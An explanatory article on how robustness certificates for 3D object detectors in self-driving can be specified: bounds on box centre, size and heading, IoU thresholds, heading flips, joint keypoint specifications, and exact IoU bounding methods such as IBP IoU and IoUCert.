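# Robustness specifications for the boxes that 3D object detectors output

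## What does a 3D detector output, and what is a certificate about it?

A 3D object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and other objects around a sensor and places a box around each of them in three-dimensional space. In self-driving cars, the software that predicts how traffic will move and the software that plans a route both start from these boxes. Modern detectors are neural networks, and a small change to their input can change their output a great deal. A slight turn of the car ahead can make a detector miss it, as Huang, Chu and colleagues note in *COMMIT* (2025), which presents a certification method for detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit has such an effect. The proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen, and for a list of boxes there are several reasonable statements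 that guarantee different things.

### From a laser scan to a list of boxes

A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser light. It sweeps a fixed number of beams around the scene and records, for each measurement, the distance to the reflecting surface, the horizontal and vertical angle of the beam, and the strength of the reflection. The raw result is a grid of distances, which software converts into a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes both formats. The scanner used for *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a large public driving dataset, has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and records up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most about 70,000 per turn. The points are spread very unevenly. An object 3 m from the car may have 12,000 points on it, while one at 80 m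 has no more than about 100. The detector therefore has to work out a distant car's complete box from a few points on the side that faces the sensor.

The output is a set of detections. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines each one as a box, a class and a score, with the box written as seven numbers:

b = (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ)

The first three numbers are the coordinates of the centre, the next three are the length, width and height, and θ is the heading, the angle about the vertical axis that determines which way the object faces. A box in space has three rotation angles. According to the survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022), most driving applications keep only the heading, which is reasonable for objects that stand on a road. Here z points up, whereas Huang and colleagues let y point up. nuScenes also requires a velocity for each object.

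Take as standing examples a car 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high, and a pedestrian whose box measures 0.8 m by 0.6 m by 1.73 m. With x pointing forward, y to the left and the origin on the road below the sensor, a detector might return this list for one scan:

| Class | Centre x, y, z (m) | Length, width, height (m) | Heading | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20.0, 2.0, 0.80 | 4.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 0° | 0.92 |
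| Pedestrian | 12.0, −3.0, 0.87 | 0.8, 0.6, 1.73 | 90° | 0.61 |

This list has no fixed length. The network first proposes many more boxes than there are objects, and *UAV Position Estimation using a LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection Method* (2025) notes that many of these proposals overlap and belong to the same object. Two filters then reduce their number. A confidence threshold drops every box whose score is too low, and non-maximum suppression deletes a box when it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The threshold is a choice. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses 0.2 for its evaluation, while Huang and colleagues count a vehicle as detected only if its score is at least 0.8. The pedestrian in the table is on the list at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.8, although the network computed the same numbers in both cases.

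With both filters, a small change in the network's output can remove a whole box, as when a score drops from 0.201 to 0.199. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) gives conditions under which one output box is certain to contain the whole real object, but only with a modified version of non-maximum suppression. In the standard version, a neighbouring box with a higher score can delete the box that carries the guarantee. A useful statement about a detector therefore has to be about the final list of boxes, after both filters.

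### How benchmarks decide that a box is right

Researchers needed a rule for judging boxes long before anyone tried to certify them. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For two boxes A and B it is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = Vol(A ∩ B) / Vol(A ∪ B)

The IoU equals 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes have the same size and heading, and one is shifted by a distance d along the length l, their IoU is (l − d)/(l + d). Shifting the example car's box forward by 0.4 m gives an IoU of 3.6/4.4, or about 0.82. The same shift gives the pedestrian's box an IoU of 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33.

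KITTI, the oldest of the well-known driving benchmarks, uses IoU with the true box, which human annotators drew around the real object. Its page *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) requires 70% overlap for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. That page covers boxes in 2D images, but the 3D benchmark works the same way with 3D overlap. *VoxelNet* (2017), an early LiDAR detector, reports its results at the same thresholds, both in full 3D and in bird's-eye view, which compares only the boxes' outlines on the ground. By this rule, the shifted car still counts as found, but the shifted pedestrian does not.

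nuScenes drops overlap for this purpose. A predicted box matches a true box of the same class if their centres lie closer than a threshold on the ground plane, and the benchmark averages its results over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Both shifted boxes pass at all four. Caesar and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. They wanted to separate finding an object from getting its size and orientation right, and they observed that objects with a small footprint easily end up with an IoU of zero after a small error in position. The example pedestrian gets there after a sideways shift of 0.6 m. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that sparse LiDAR data often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent anyway. Once nuScenes has matched a box, it reports the errors in position, size and heading separately.

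KITTI combines every error into a single number, while nuScenes scores detection and measurement separately. Neither set of thresholds is a safety limit. Mao and colleagues point out that such scores may penalize a missed object near the car about as much as one far away.

### Specification, perturbation set, certificate

A specification is the statement to be proved. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, and the verification problem is whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. In robustness work the input condition describes the surroundings of one recorded input x. All the altered inputs that it admits form the perturbation set S(x). For a LiDAR scan this might be every point cloud in which the shifts of the individual points, squared,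 summed and put under a root, come to at most 0.5 m. It might also be every scan that the sensor would record if the car ahead turned by up to 30°. Writing f for the detector and P for the required property of its output, the general form is:

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) satisfies P

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one scan x. Each scan needs its own proof, so papers report the share of test scenes on which certification succeeds.

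A certificate must hold for every input in a region. As *Generate and Verify* (2020) stresses, that region contains infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing can cover it. Researchers usually test robustness by attacking a detector, but when an attack succeeds, it is unclear whether the detector was weak or the attack particularly strong, as *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a study of six LiDAR detectors, explains. A successful attack does refute the specification, because a single counterexample is enough. The annual competition for verification tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, accordingly awards ten points for either a proof or a valid counterexample. It deducts 150 for a wrong answer and gives no points to a tool that runs out of time. Timeouts are common enough to keep in mind, because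 a missing certificate may only mean that the prover was too weak.

Certificates differ in the strength of their guarantees. A deterministic certificate does not depend on chance. The prover starts with limits on the input and uses them to compute limits on the output of each layer in turn, ending with the network's final output. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) does this for 2D boxes around runways in aerial images. Its runway network has three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and the paper warns that model size limits the method. Many provers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can flip results very close to the boundary of a property.

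Other certificates hold with a stated confidence and apply to a different detector. Huang and colleagues build a smoothed detector, which runs the original network on many noisy copies of the input and reports the median of each output number. Their guarantee applies to this smoothed detector, not to the original network. To certify it against turns of the car ahead by up to 30° either way, they cut the range into 600 slices of 0.1° and draw 1,000 noisy samples for each. The guarantee covers every angle in the range, given an assumption about how the input changes within a slice, which they checked by experiment. Its overall confidence is 95%, which allows for a 5% chance of unlucky random draws, not for 5% of the angles being unsafe.

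One can also leave the detector as it is and estimate its failure rate statistically, by drawing perturbations at random, running the detector on each and counting the failures. If 1,000 independent draws produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate under that sampling distribution is below about 0.3%. This works for a network of any size, but it bounds how often failures occur without ruling them out, and an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. Because the result is not a claim about every x′, it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

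### Why a detector has no obvious P

For a classifier, a network that assigns one label to each input, P is easy to choose. In *The CAISAR Platform*, which describes a tool for writing and checking specifications, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition of local robustness: if x′ lies within a distance ε of x, then f(x′) = f(x), meaning the label stays the same. They observe that most research on verifying machine learning has concentrated on this property, because it is well defined for any classifier, whereas correct behaviour on images usually can't be specified directly. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, for example.

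Put a detector into the same formula and it demands that every number of every box stay exactly equal. Almost any perturbation breaks that, since moving a few points by a millimetre will move the box too, if only by a fraction of a millimetre. Equality has to give way to some tolerance, and a tolerance involves decisions that a classifier never required. How far may the centre drift? Is a heading error of 5° better or worse than 10 cm of missing length? If the perturbed list holds three boxes where the clean one held two, which of them is the car? (Any answer to the last question needs a matching, a rule for pairing boxes across the two lists.)

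Until recently, the tools limited which properties a specification could express. Alberti and colleagues complain that VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, allowed only linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. It could express an interval for a box's length but not a ratio of two volumes. Version 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, handles nonlinear operations and so can express more properties, though users still have to choose which one to specify.

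Researchers have three main families of P to choose from:

- Parameter bounds keep each number of the box within an interval. For the example car, this could mean a centre within 0.3 m of where it was, a length between 3.8 and 4.2 m and a heading within 5°.
- A minimum IoU requires the perturbed box to overlap a reference box by at least a threshold t. Cohen and colleagues prove this for 2D boxes and Huang and colleagues for 3D boxes, the latter mainly with t = 0.5, which is laxer than KITTI's 0.7 for cars.
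- An existence guarantee requires only that the detector still report the object. The 2D detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) asks for at least one box that predicts the same object with a score above a preset threshold.

The families depend on one another. A limit on the car's centre is of little use if the car's box can be removed for scoring below the confidence threshold, and a box that is kept can still be in the wrong place.

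The first two also need a reference box. One candidate is the clean box, the detector's own output for the unaltered scan. It requires no annotation, so this type of certificate is possible for an unlabelled scan. The certificate guarantees stability, but *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) objects that a stable output need not be correct. If the clean box is a metre away from the real car, a tight certificate guarantees that the box stays about a metre away.

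Measuring against the true box fixes this, but limits certificates to annotated data. Cohen and colleagues use this approach and assume that their perturbations do not move the true box. This assumption is clearly correct for noise, brightness and contrast.

A fixed reference box is no longer right when the perturbation moves the object. Huang and colleagues turn the car ahead by up to 30° and, in a second set of experiments, place it anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. The correct answer then changes with the input, so the sensible reference is the true box moved along with the object. If the example car turns by 30° about its centre, a detector that follows the turn perfectly returns a box whose IoU with the original true box is only 0.59, so it fails KITTI's threshold when measured against the fixed reference.

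## What does it mean to bound a box's centre, size and heading?

The most direct specification gives each of a box's seven numbers its own tolerance. Let (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ) be the clean box, and let primes mark the perturbed box of the same object. For every input in the perturbation set, the specification requires:

|x′ − x| ≤ τ_x, |y′ − y| ≤ τ_y, |z′ − z| ≤ τ_z

1/ρ ≤ l′/l ≤ ρ, and likewise for w and h

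d(θ′, θ) ≤ τ_θ

Each τ is a tolerance in metres or degrees, ρ is a ratio such as 1.05, and d is a difference between angles, which needs a careful definition. These bounds apply only if the detector still returns a box for the object.

Bounding a box's centre, size and heading means choosing many tolerances. The ApolloScape car benchmark set separate thresholds for each type of error, 10 × 3 in all, which Caesar and colleagues criticised as complex, arbitrary and unintuitive. A certificate can postpone the choice by giving an interval for each of the box's seven parameters, as Huang and colleagues do. Whoever uses the box can then compare those intervals with what the application needs.

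### Centre and size

A bound on the centre limits how far the object can appear to move. When a planner is following another car, the position of that car's rear face matters more, and it also depends on the car's length. The example car has its centre 20.0 m ahead and is 4.0 m long, so its rear face is at x − l/2 = 18.0 m. With tolerances of 0.3 m on the centre and 0.2 m on the length, the reported rear face can be anywhere from 17.6 to 18.4 m. Separate tolerances of 0.3 m forwards and 0.3 m sideways also combine to allow a diagonal shift of 0.42 m. Bounding the straight-line distance between the centres on the ground avoids this, and nuScenes measures position error with that distance.

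For the dimensions, a ratio is often more natural than a tolerance in metres, because many detectors predict sizes as ratios. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) presents a LiDAR detector that starts from an anchor, a standard box for each class. For each dimension, the network outputs the logarithm of the size divided by the anchor's size. If a prover bounds the change in the output for length by 0.05, the length stays within a factor of e^0.05, or about 5%, which is 20 cm for the example car and 4 cm for the pedestrian. The network also divides the horizontal position of the centre by the diagonal of the anchor's footprint, which is 4.2 m for cars and 1.0 m for pedestrians. A bound of 0.1 on that output allows 42 cm for a car but only 10 cm for a pedestrian.

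Some scaling of this kind is hard to avoid, because the same shift reduces overlap far more for a pedestrian's box than for a car's. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduces the Waymo Open Dataset, uses the same IoU thresholds as KITTI. The ONCE benchmark keeps 0.7 for vehicles but lowers the threshold to 0.3 for pedestrians, according to *AD-PT* (2023). Even at 0.3, the example pedestrian's box can shift only 0.43 m along its length, compared with 0.71 m for the car's box at 0.7.

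On the other hand, if a self-driving car passes a pedestrian with a metre to spare, a 0.3 m error reduces that clearance by as much as it would for a larger object. Although tolerances proportional to object size suit what detectors can achieve, driving safely requires limits in metres.

The reference box also affects which tolerances are realistic. The best LiDAR entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge had a mean centre error of 0.30 m and a mean heading error of 0.38 radians, or 22°, averaged over classes. For many objects, its boxes would probably have fallen outside tolerances of 0.3 m and 5° around the true box even on unperturbed scans, but the same tolerances around the clean box may still have been achievable.

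### Heading is an angle on a circle

Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but plain subtraction gives 358°. The wrapped difference corrects this. For angles between 0° and 360° it is:

d(θ, θ′) = min(|θ − θ′|, 360° − |θ − θ′|)

The smaller angle between two headings is never more than 180°, and Sun and colleagues build their heading metric on it. *Argoverse 2* (2023), which describes another driving dataset, gives the orientation error as the plain absolute difference between the headings, which is correct only if the software wraps the result.

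A heading tolerance of 5° around 0° covers the arc from 355° through 0° to 5°. An ordinary interval, with a lower and an upper limit, cannot represent that arc on a scale from 0° to 360°. The smallest ordinary interval that contains both 359° and 1° runs from 1° to 359°, which excludes almost nothing. Huang and colleagues treat heading as a number between 0 and 2π, so their intervals can have this problem when objects face close to the zero direction, as can medians of angles.

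Many detectors avoid the jump at 360° by predicting the sine and cosine of the heading and recovering the angle from them. A prover can turn bounds on these two outputs into an arc. Suppose the sine output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and the cosine output between 0.9 and 1.1. The cosine output can exceed 1 because the network does not force the squares of the two outputs to sum to 1. The heading then stays within arctan(0.1/0.9), or 6.3°, of zero. If both intervals contain zero, however, every heading is possible.

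Other detectors divide the circle into bins, choose a bin and predict a small correction within it. *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* describes versions with two overlapping bins and with twelve separate ones. *FCAF3D* (2021) reports that all the leading point-cloud detectors of its time use some form of this approach. To bound the final heading, a prover has to account for every bin the detector might choose under some perturbation, together with that bin's correction.

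### The same box, facing backwards

If a detector turns a box by 180° about its centre, the box fills the same space, so its IoU with the original is 1 and every bound on centre and size still holds. But the detector reports that a car driving away is facing the sensor.

Cui, Chou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models* that knowing which end of a vehicle is the front matters most when the vehicle is standing still, moving slowly or reversing. When a car is moving steadily forward, software can infer its front from the direction of travel. LiDAR makes this harder because a car's front and back look similar in a point cloud, especially at a distance.

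Some detectors don't distinguish a vehicle's front from its back. They predict the sine and cosine of 2θ, which are the same for θ and θ + 180°, or they train the angle on the sine of its error, which is zero both when the heading is correct and when it is off by 180°. Cui and colleagues compared these half-range methods with full-range ones on vehicles in nuScenes. Average precision (AP) in the table is the usual detection score, computed here at an IoU threshold of 0.7. It rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

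| What the network predicts | AP | Heading error, flips ignored | Heading error, flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine of 2θ | 60.8 | 1.7° | 59.9° |
| θ, trained on the sine of the error | 59.5 | 2.1° | 60.2° |
| Sine and cosine of θ | 57.1 | 2.3° | 8.2° |
| Sine and cosine of θ, plus a flip probability | 60.7 | 1.7° | 9.6° |

For the half-range methods, the researchers guessed the front from the vehicle's predicted path. If most errors are close to either 2° or 180°, a mean error of 60° implies that about a third of the vehicles face the wrong way. For plain sine and cosine, the same estimate gives about one in thirty, but AP is nearly four points lower. Cui and colleagues suspect that heavy penalties for flipped boxes use up learning capacity the network needs for detection. Their method, in the last row, adds an output for the probability that the heading is flipped. Training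 then penalises a flipped box through that output instead of through the angle, which recovers almost all of the lost AP.

Yan and colleagues solve the problem differently. They train the angle on the sine of its error and add a direction classifier, which assigns headings above zero to one class and the rest to the other. Headings of 1° and −1° therefore belong to different classes although they are only 2° apart. A specification that required the direction class to stay the same would reject this harmless change, so the requirement should apply to the final heading, after the detector has combined the angle and the direction class.

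Plain AP doesn't detect flips, because it counts a flipped box as correct. Benchmarks add scores that weight each correct detection by its heading error, d. KITTI's weight is (1 + cos d)/2. Waymo's is in effect 1 − d/180°, although the formula printed by Sun and colleagues omits the "one minus". A detection with a 30° error gets 93% of full credit under KITTI's rule and 83% under Waymo's, and a flipped box gets none under either. For the Waymo baseline detector, counting heading lowers the vehicle score only from 63.3 to 62.8, but lowers the pedestrian score from 62.1 to 50.2. Very roughly, these drops correspond to mean heading errors of 1° to 2° for vehicles and 35° for pedestrians.

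A pedestrian's box has a nearly square footprint, so its shape gives little indication of its heading. *Detecting Rotated Objects as Gaussian Distributions and Its 3-D Generalization* (2022) treats square footprints as a special case because even a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged. nuScenes ignores flips in its heading error for barriers and does not score heading for traffic cones.

All these scores are averages. A mean error of 3° could come from cars that are each 3° off, or from one car in sixty flipped by 180° with the rest exact. A certificate covers the worst case, so it has to specify whether a flip is allowed. The condition d(θ′, θ) ≤ 5° rules out a flip. The weaker condition min(d, 180° − d) ≤ 5° allows one, because it bounds only the line along which the car lies. That may be enough to keep clear of a parked car, but not to predict which way it will pull out.

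The weaker condition can also preserve information that a single heading interval loses. Suppose some perturbation flips the car's predicted heading, but the heading always stays within 5° of either 0° or 180°. The smallest single arc that covers all these headings is 190° wide, so the interval alone doesn't show that the predicted axis of the car hardly moved.

### Separate intervals and joint conditions

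Seven separate intervals allow every combination of values inside them, including ones the detector never outputs. Suppose that the LiDAR points on the example car's rear face fix that face at 18.0 m under every perturbation, while the estimated length varies between 3.6 and 4.4 m. The centre then moves with the length, from 19.8 to 20.2 m. If a prover reports only these two intervals, they also allow the longest car at the nearest centre, with its rear face at 17.6 m, and the shortest car at the farthest centre, with its rear face at 18.4 m. The certificate therefore allows a 0.8 m range for the rear face, even though its position is fixed.

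A joint specification states the condition on a combination of box parameters, for example |(x′ − l′/2) − 18.0| ≤ 0.1. A prover that tracks how x′ and l′ vary together can prove this, but separate intervals for x′ and l′ are not enough.

How strongly the errors are linked depends partly on which numbers the network predicts. *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry* (2016) tested a camera-based design that calculates a box's size from its heading, the image position of its centre and a surrounding 2D box. When the researchers added realistic noise to the true heading or centre and left the 2D box unchanged, small errors in these inputs produced large errors in size.

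Bounding each output separately can also make the requirement too strict. If an application needs a condition on a combination of outputs, but the verification tool can check only one output at a time, the specification's writer must divide the permitted error among the outputs. Each share must be small enough that the condition holds even when all the errors reinforce each other.

### A joint specification for image keypoints

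The clearest measurement of this drawback comes from outside 3D box detection. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a network that finds 23 keypoints (fixed landmarks on a parked aeroplane) in a camera image. Another program uses the keypoints to calculate the aeroplane's pose (its position and rotation relative to the camera). For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, which is a grid of scores over the image, and takes the highest-scoring pixel as the keypoint's location.

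The requirement starts with limits on the pose error. At the loosest setting, the rotation may be off by up to 10° about each axis and the position by up to 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes. A linear approximation expresses each of the six pose errors as a weighted sum of the 46 pixel errors, two for each keypoint. The joint specification requires every weighted sum to stay within its limit, so errors in different keypoints can cancel. The certificate covers the keypoints, and how well it bounds the pose error depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation.

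The baseline is an earlier method from *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The verification tools available to them could not handle dependence between keypoints, so they gave each pixel error its own tolerance. To choose the tolerances, they replaced every weight in the sums with its absolute value, which ignores cancellation between errors, and then made the tolerances as large as possible.

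Luo and Liu illustrate the loss with two keypoints in an image of 3 by 3 pixels, one at the centre and one in the top-left corner. The four pixel errors must add up to −1, 0 or 1. Of the 81 ways to place the two keypoints, 30 meet this requirement, but only three satisfy the separate tolerances. In those three, the central keypoint moves at most one pixel sideways and the other does not move.

Verification of the joint specification has two steps:

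1. A reachability tool follows the whole set of altered images through the network and computes a set that contains every heatmap they can produce. The set is a zonotope: a central point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Outputs that share a direction vary together, so the zonotope preserves much of their dependence.
2. A solver searches this set for heatmaps whose highest-scoring pixels would break the requirement. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. If no solution exists, the specification is proved. If one does exist, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope may contain heatmaps that no image produces.

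The perturbation set contains all blends of an original image with one or more altered copies. In the first experiment, the altered copy shows an extra object, such as a person or a vehicle, that does not overlap the aeroplane. The table gives the number of images each method certified, out of those where the network's keypoints were acceptable before perturbation. The testing column gives the number of images for which 100 random blends produced no failure, which is an upper limit on the number any correct prover could certify.

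| Pose tolerance (rotation; position) | No failure in testing | Joint specification | Separate tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4, 20 m | 200 of 200 | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 |
| 5°; 2, 2, 10 m | 198 of 198 | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8, 4 m | 190 of 190 | 136 of 190 | 0 of 190 |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4, 2 m | 86 of 97 | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 |

At the second tolerance, the baseline certifies no images, while the joint method certifies 196. A likely reason is that pixel errors are whole numbers, so a small budget split 46 ways leaves many keypoints with no allowed error. The comparison does not test the specification alone, because the baseline also replaces the last stage of the network with one that averages neighbouring pixels. Luo and Liu attribute the remaining gap between proof and testing in the last two rows to the zonotope, which is larger than the true set of outputs.

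The joint method's advantage shrinks under harder perturbations. With four extra objects that all overlap the aeroplane, the joint method certifies 65 of 126 images at the loosest tolerance, and the baseline certifies 39. The joint method is also slower in this setting, averaging 231 seconds per image against the baseline's 66.

### From keypoints to the corners of a box

None of these results is about a 3D detector. The network locates keypoints in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, there is one aeroplane, and the number of keypoints is fixed. No step can delete an object, and outputs don't have to be matched to objects.

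The same form of specification can also be used for boxes, with the eight corners in place of the keypoints. Seven numbers determine all 24 corner coordinates, so the corners' errors are even more closely linked than those of separate landmarks. Using corners also expresses every error in metres. A heading error of 5° moves each corner of the example car's box by 19 cm and of the pedestrian's by 4 cm. *Rethinking the Encoding and Annotating of 3D Bounding Box* (2025) argues for corner-based boxes partly because the usual centre-based description is sensitive to errors in heading and in the height of the centre.

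A box's corners show its direction of travel only if they are labelled. Turning the box by 180° moves its front-left corner by the full diagonal of the footprint, 4.4 m for the example car, but leaves the unlabelled set of eight corners unchanged. Yan and colleagues similarly object that detectors that predict corners cannot determine an object's direction.

Part of the proof would become simpler. SECOND outputs a box's numbers directly, so there is no highest-scoring pixel to search for within a heatmap. If the outputs lie in a zonotope with centre C and directions G₁, …, G_m, the largest value of any weighted sum a·v over that set is:

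a·C + |a·G₁| + … + |a·G_m|

For the car whose rear face stays fixed, one direction moves the centre by 0.2 m and the length by 0.4 m. This changes the rear face's position, x − l/2, by 0.2 − 0.4/2 = 0, so the formula keeps the rear face fixed, which the two separate intervals did not. Corner positions also depend on the sine and cosine of the heading, and SECOND computes sizes with an exponential, so a real proof would need linear bounds on those functions as well.

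Obtaining a tight zonotope is harder. Luo and Liu's network has about 657,000 parameters and a small, regular input, whereas SECOND sorts a point cloud into thousands of small cells and uses about 70,000 anchors per scan.

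## How much overlap do such bounds guarantee?

To tell from intervals for a box's centre, size and heading whether a benchmark would still accept the box, one needs the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals can have. If this minimum is at least t, the parameter bounds also prove the IoU specification.

### What a given error costs

Suppose a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 0.30 m too far forward, 0.15 m too far to the side and 0.10 m too high. The shared volume is then the product of three shared lengths:

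| | Shared length, width, height (m) | Shared volume (m³) | Volume covered together (m³) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.70, 1.65, 1.50 | 9.16 | 2 × 11.52 − 9.16 = 13.88 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrian | 0.50, 0.45, 1.63 | 0.367 | 2 × 0.830 − 0.367 = 1.294 | 0.28 |

Both boxes fall below their KITTI IoU thresholds, which are 0.7 for the car and 0.5 for the other object. None of the car's three errors exceeds 9% of the corresponding dimension, but together they reduce the IoU by a third. Multiplying the fractions shared along each dimension gives a shared volume fraction of p = 0.795. For two boxes of equal volume, IoU = p/(2 − p), because the unshared fifth both reduces the intersection and enlarges the union.

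A larger shift in any direction lowers the overlap, so the table also gives the minimum overlap for every shift within those limits, as long as size and heading are exact.

The effects of different kinds of error on IoU do not simply add up. If each dimension of the car's box can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.05 and everything else is exact, the lowest IoU is 1/1.05³, or 0.86. Adding the same size error to the shift in the table lowers the car's minimum IoU only from 0.66 to 0.65. The worst case is a box that is 5% too small in every dimension, and such a box has less volume outside the true box than a full-size box with the same shift.

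A heading error needs some geometry. Turning a rectangle of length l and width w by an angle θ about its centre cuts four right-angled triangles off the original rectangle, in two equal pairs. Their longest sides, p and q, follow from two equations:

l = p(1 + cos θ) + q sin θ

w = q(1 + cos θ) + p sin θ

The four triangles have a total area of (p² + q²) sin θ cos θ. For the car and a 10° error, p is 1.95 m and q is 0.74 m, so the triangles take 0.74 m² from a footprint of 7.2 m². That leaves 6.46 m² of shared area and an IoU of 6.46/(14.4 − 6.46) = 0.81. The pedestrian's box keeps an IoU of 0.86 after the same turn, since its footprint is closer to a square. For the car, the equations hold up to about 48°. A quarter turn lowers the pedestrian's IoU to 0.60, which still meets KITTI's threshold, and the car's to 0.29. After a half turn, both IoUs are back at 1.

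Tolerances that sound strict can therefore guarantee less overlap than a benchmark requires. Suppose a certificate keeps the car's centre within 0.3 m on the ground and its length between 3.8 and 4.2 m, with everything else exact. The worst box is 3.8 m long and 0.3 m off to the side. It shares 5.70 m² with the true footprint, and together they cover 8.34 m², so the IoU is 0.68.

### Why bounding the formula term by term is loose

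The worst box was easy to find in these examples, but a prover needs a method that works for any intervals. Researchers developed the first such methods for 2D boxes in images, whose sides are always parallel to the image edges.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The prover computes limits for the shared area and for the predicted box's area, then combines them with the rules for adding, subtracting and dividing intervals. The result is always valid but often far too low. Seen from above, with its heading known exactly, the example car is a 2D box of 4.0 by 1.8 m. Suppose that each of its four sides can move by up to 0.1 m in or out:

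- The smallest shared area is 3.8 × 1.6 = 6.08 m².
- The largest predicted area is 4.2 × 2.0 = 8.40 m².
- Interval arithmetic combines the two and gives 6.08/(7.2 + 8.40 − 6.08) = 0.64.

The prover's lower bound combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted area, but no single box has both. The shared area is smallest when all four sides move inwards, and the predicted area is largest when they all move outwards. The true minimum overlap ratio is 6.08/7.2 = 0.84, for the box with every side moved inwards. At a threshold of 0.7, the prover would fail to certify a safe box because its lower bound is below the threshold. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1.18 for the overlap ratio, which cannot exceed 1.

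Cohen and colleagues replace this calculation with an exact one in their method IBP IoU (IBP stands for interval bound propagation), which a later paper presents as VerifIoU. The method works because moving any one side of an upright box closer to the matching side of the true box never lowers the IoU, wherever the other three sides are. The IoU is therefore highest when every side is as close to the true one as its interval permits. It is lowest for one of the 16 boxes that have every side at an end of its interval, so the prover can try them all. If the intervals are so wide that the left side could pass the right one, the lower limit is zero.

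They tested both calculations on two small networks that output the four box coordinates directly. One finds handwritten digits and the other finds runways. The table shows how many runway boxes each calculation certified at an IoU of at least 0.5, using the same limits on the network's outputs:

| Perturbation | Size | Term by term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
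| Noise on every pixel | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |

The exact calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, because bounding the network takes far longer. But it can't compensate for loose limits on the network's outputs. At the lower noise level, a cruder method of bounding the network reduced the exact calculation's result from 97.2% to 8.3%. With the crudest method, neither calculation certified any boxes.

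### Exact limits for boxes described by centre and size

The 16-box rule is exact only if the prover starts with a separate interval for each side. Most detectors instead start from anchors, as the LiDAR detector SECOND does, and predict offsets that set the box's centre and size. Converting intervals for these offsets into intervals for the sides loses information.

Suppose the car's centre can be off by 0.1 m in each direction on the ground, and its length and width by 0.2 m each. The minimum IoU is again 0.84, because the smallest box these limits permit is 3.8 by 1.6 m. Each side can move by up to 0.2 m, 0.1 m from the error in the centre and 0.1 m from the error in size. Treating the four sides as independent would therefore give a minimum IoU of only 0.70, for a box of 3.6 by 1.4 m, which is smaller than the size limits permit.

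Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, avoid the conversion. Take the horizontal direction first, and call the positions of the box's left and right sides a and b. Limits on the centre are limits on a + b, and limits on the width are limits on b − a. In a plane with axes a and b, the permitted pairs fill a tilted rectangle. The IoU has no peak or trough in the interior of this region, except where a side coincides with a true side and the formula has a kink. Along each edge, between kinks, it is either constant or changes in one direction only. The highest and lowest values must therefore occur at one of 13 points:

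- the four corners of the tilted rectangle
- eight points where the lines along its edges meet the position of the true left or right side
- the true pair of sides itself.

The vertical direction also has 13 candidates, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The prover discards those that violate the limits or do not form a proper box, computes the IoU of the rest, and takes the lowest and highest values.

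This works for any detector in which each offset controls one number of the box and increasing the offset always moves that number in the same direction. SSD, an anchor-based image detector, multiplies the anchor's width by an exponential of the offset, while the version of YOLOv3 in the paper uses the square of an S-shaped function. In both cases, the limits on the offset give exact limits on the width. The limits on the IoU are the tightest possible for separate intervals, but they don't account for any link between the offsets, such as a centre that always moves together with the length.

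A detector proposes many boxes, and a perturbation can change which one scores highest. If one box's score can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, either could score highest. IoUCert therefore checks every box that could have the top score and requires all of them to reach the IoU threshold with the true box. If the bounds are too loose to decide this, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and checks each one.

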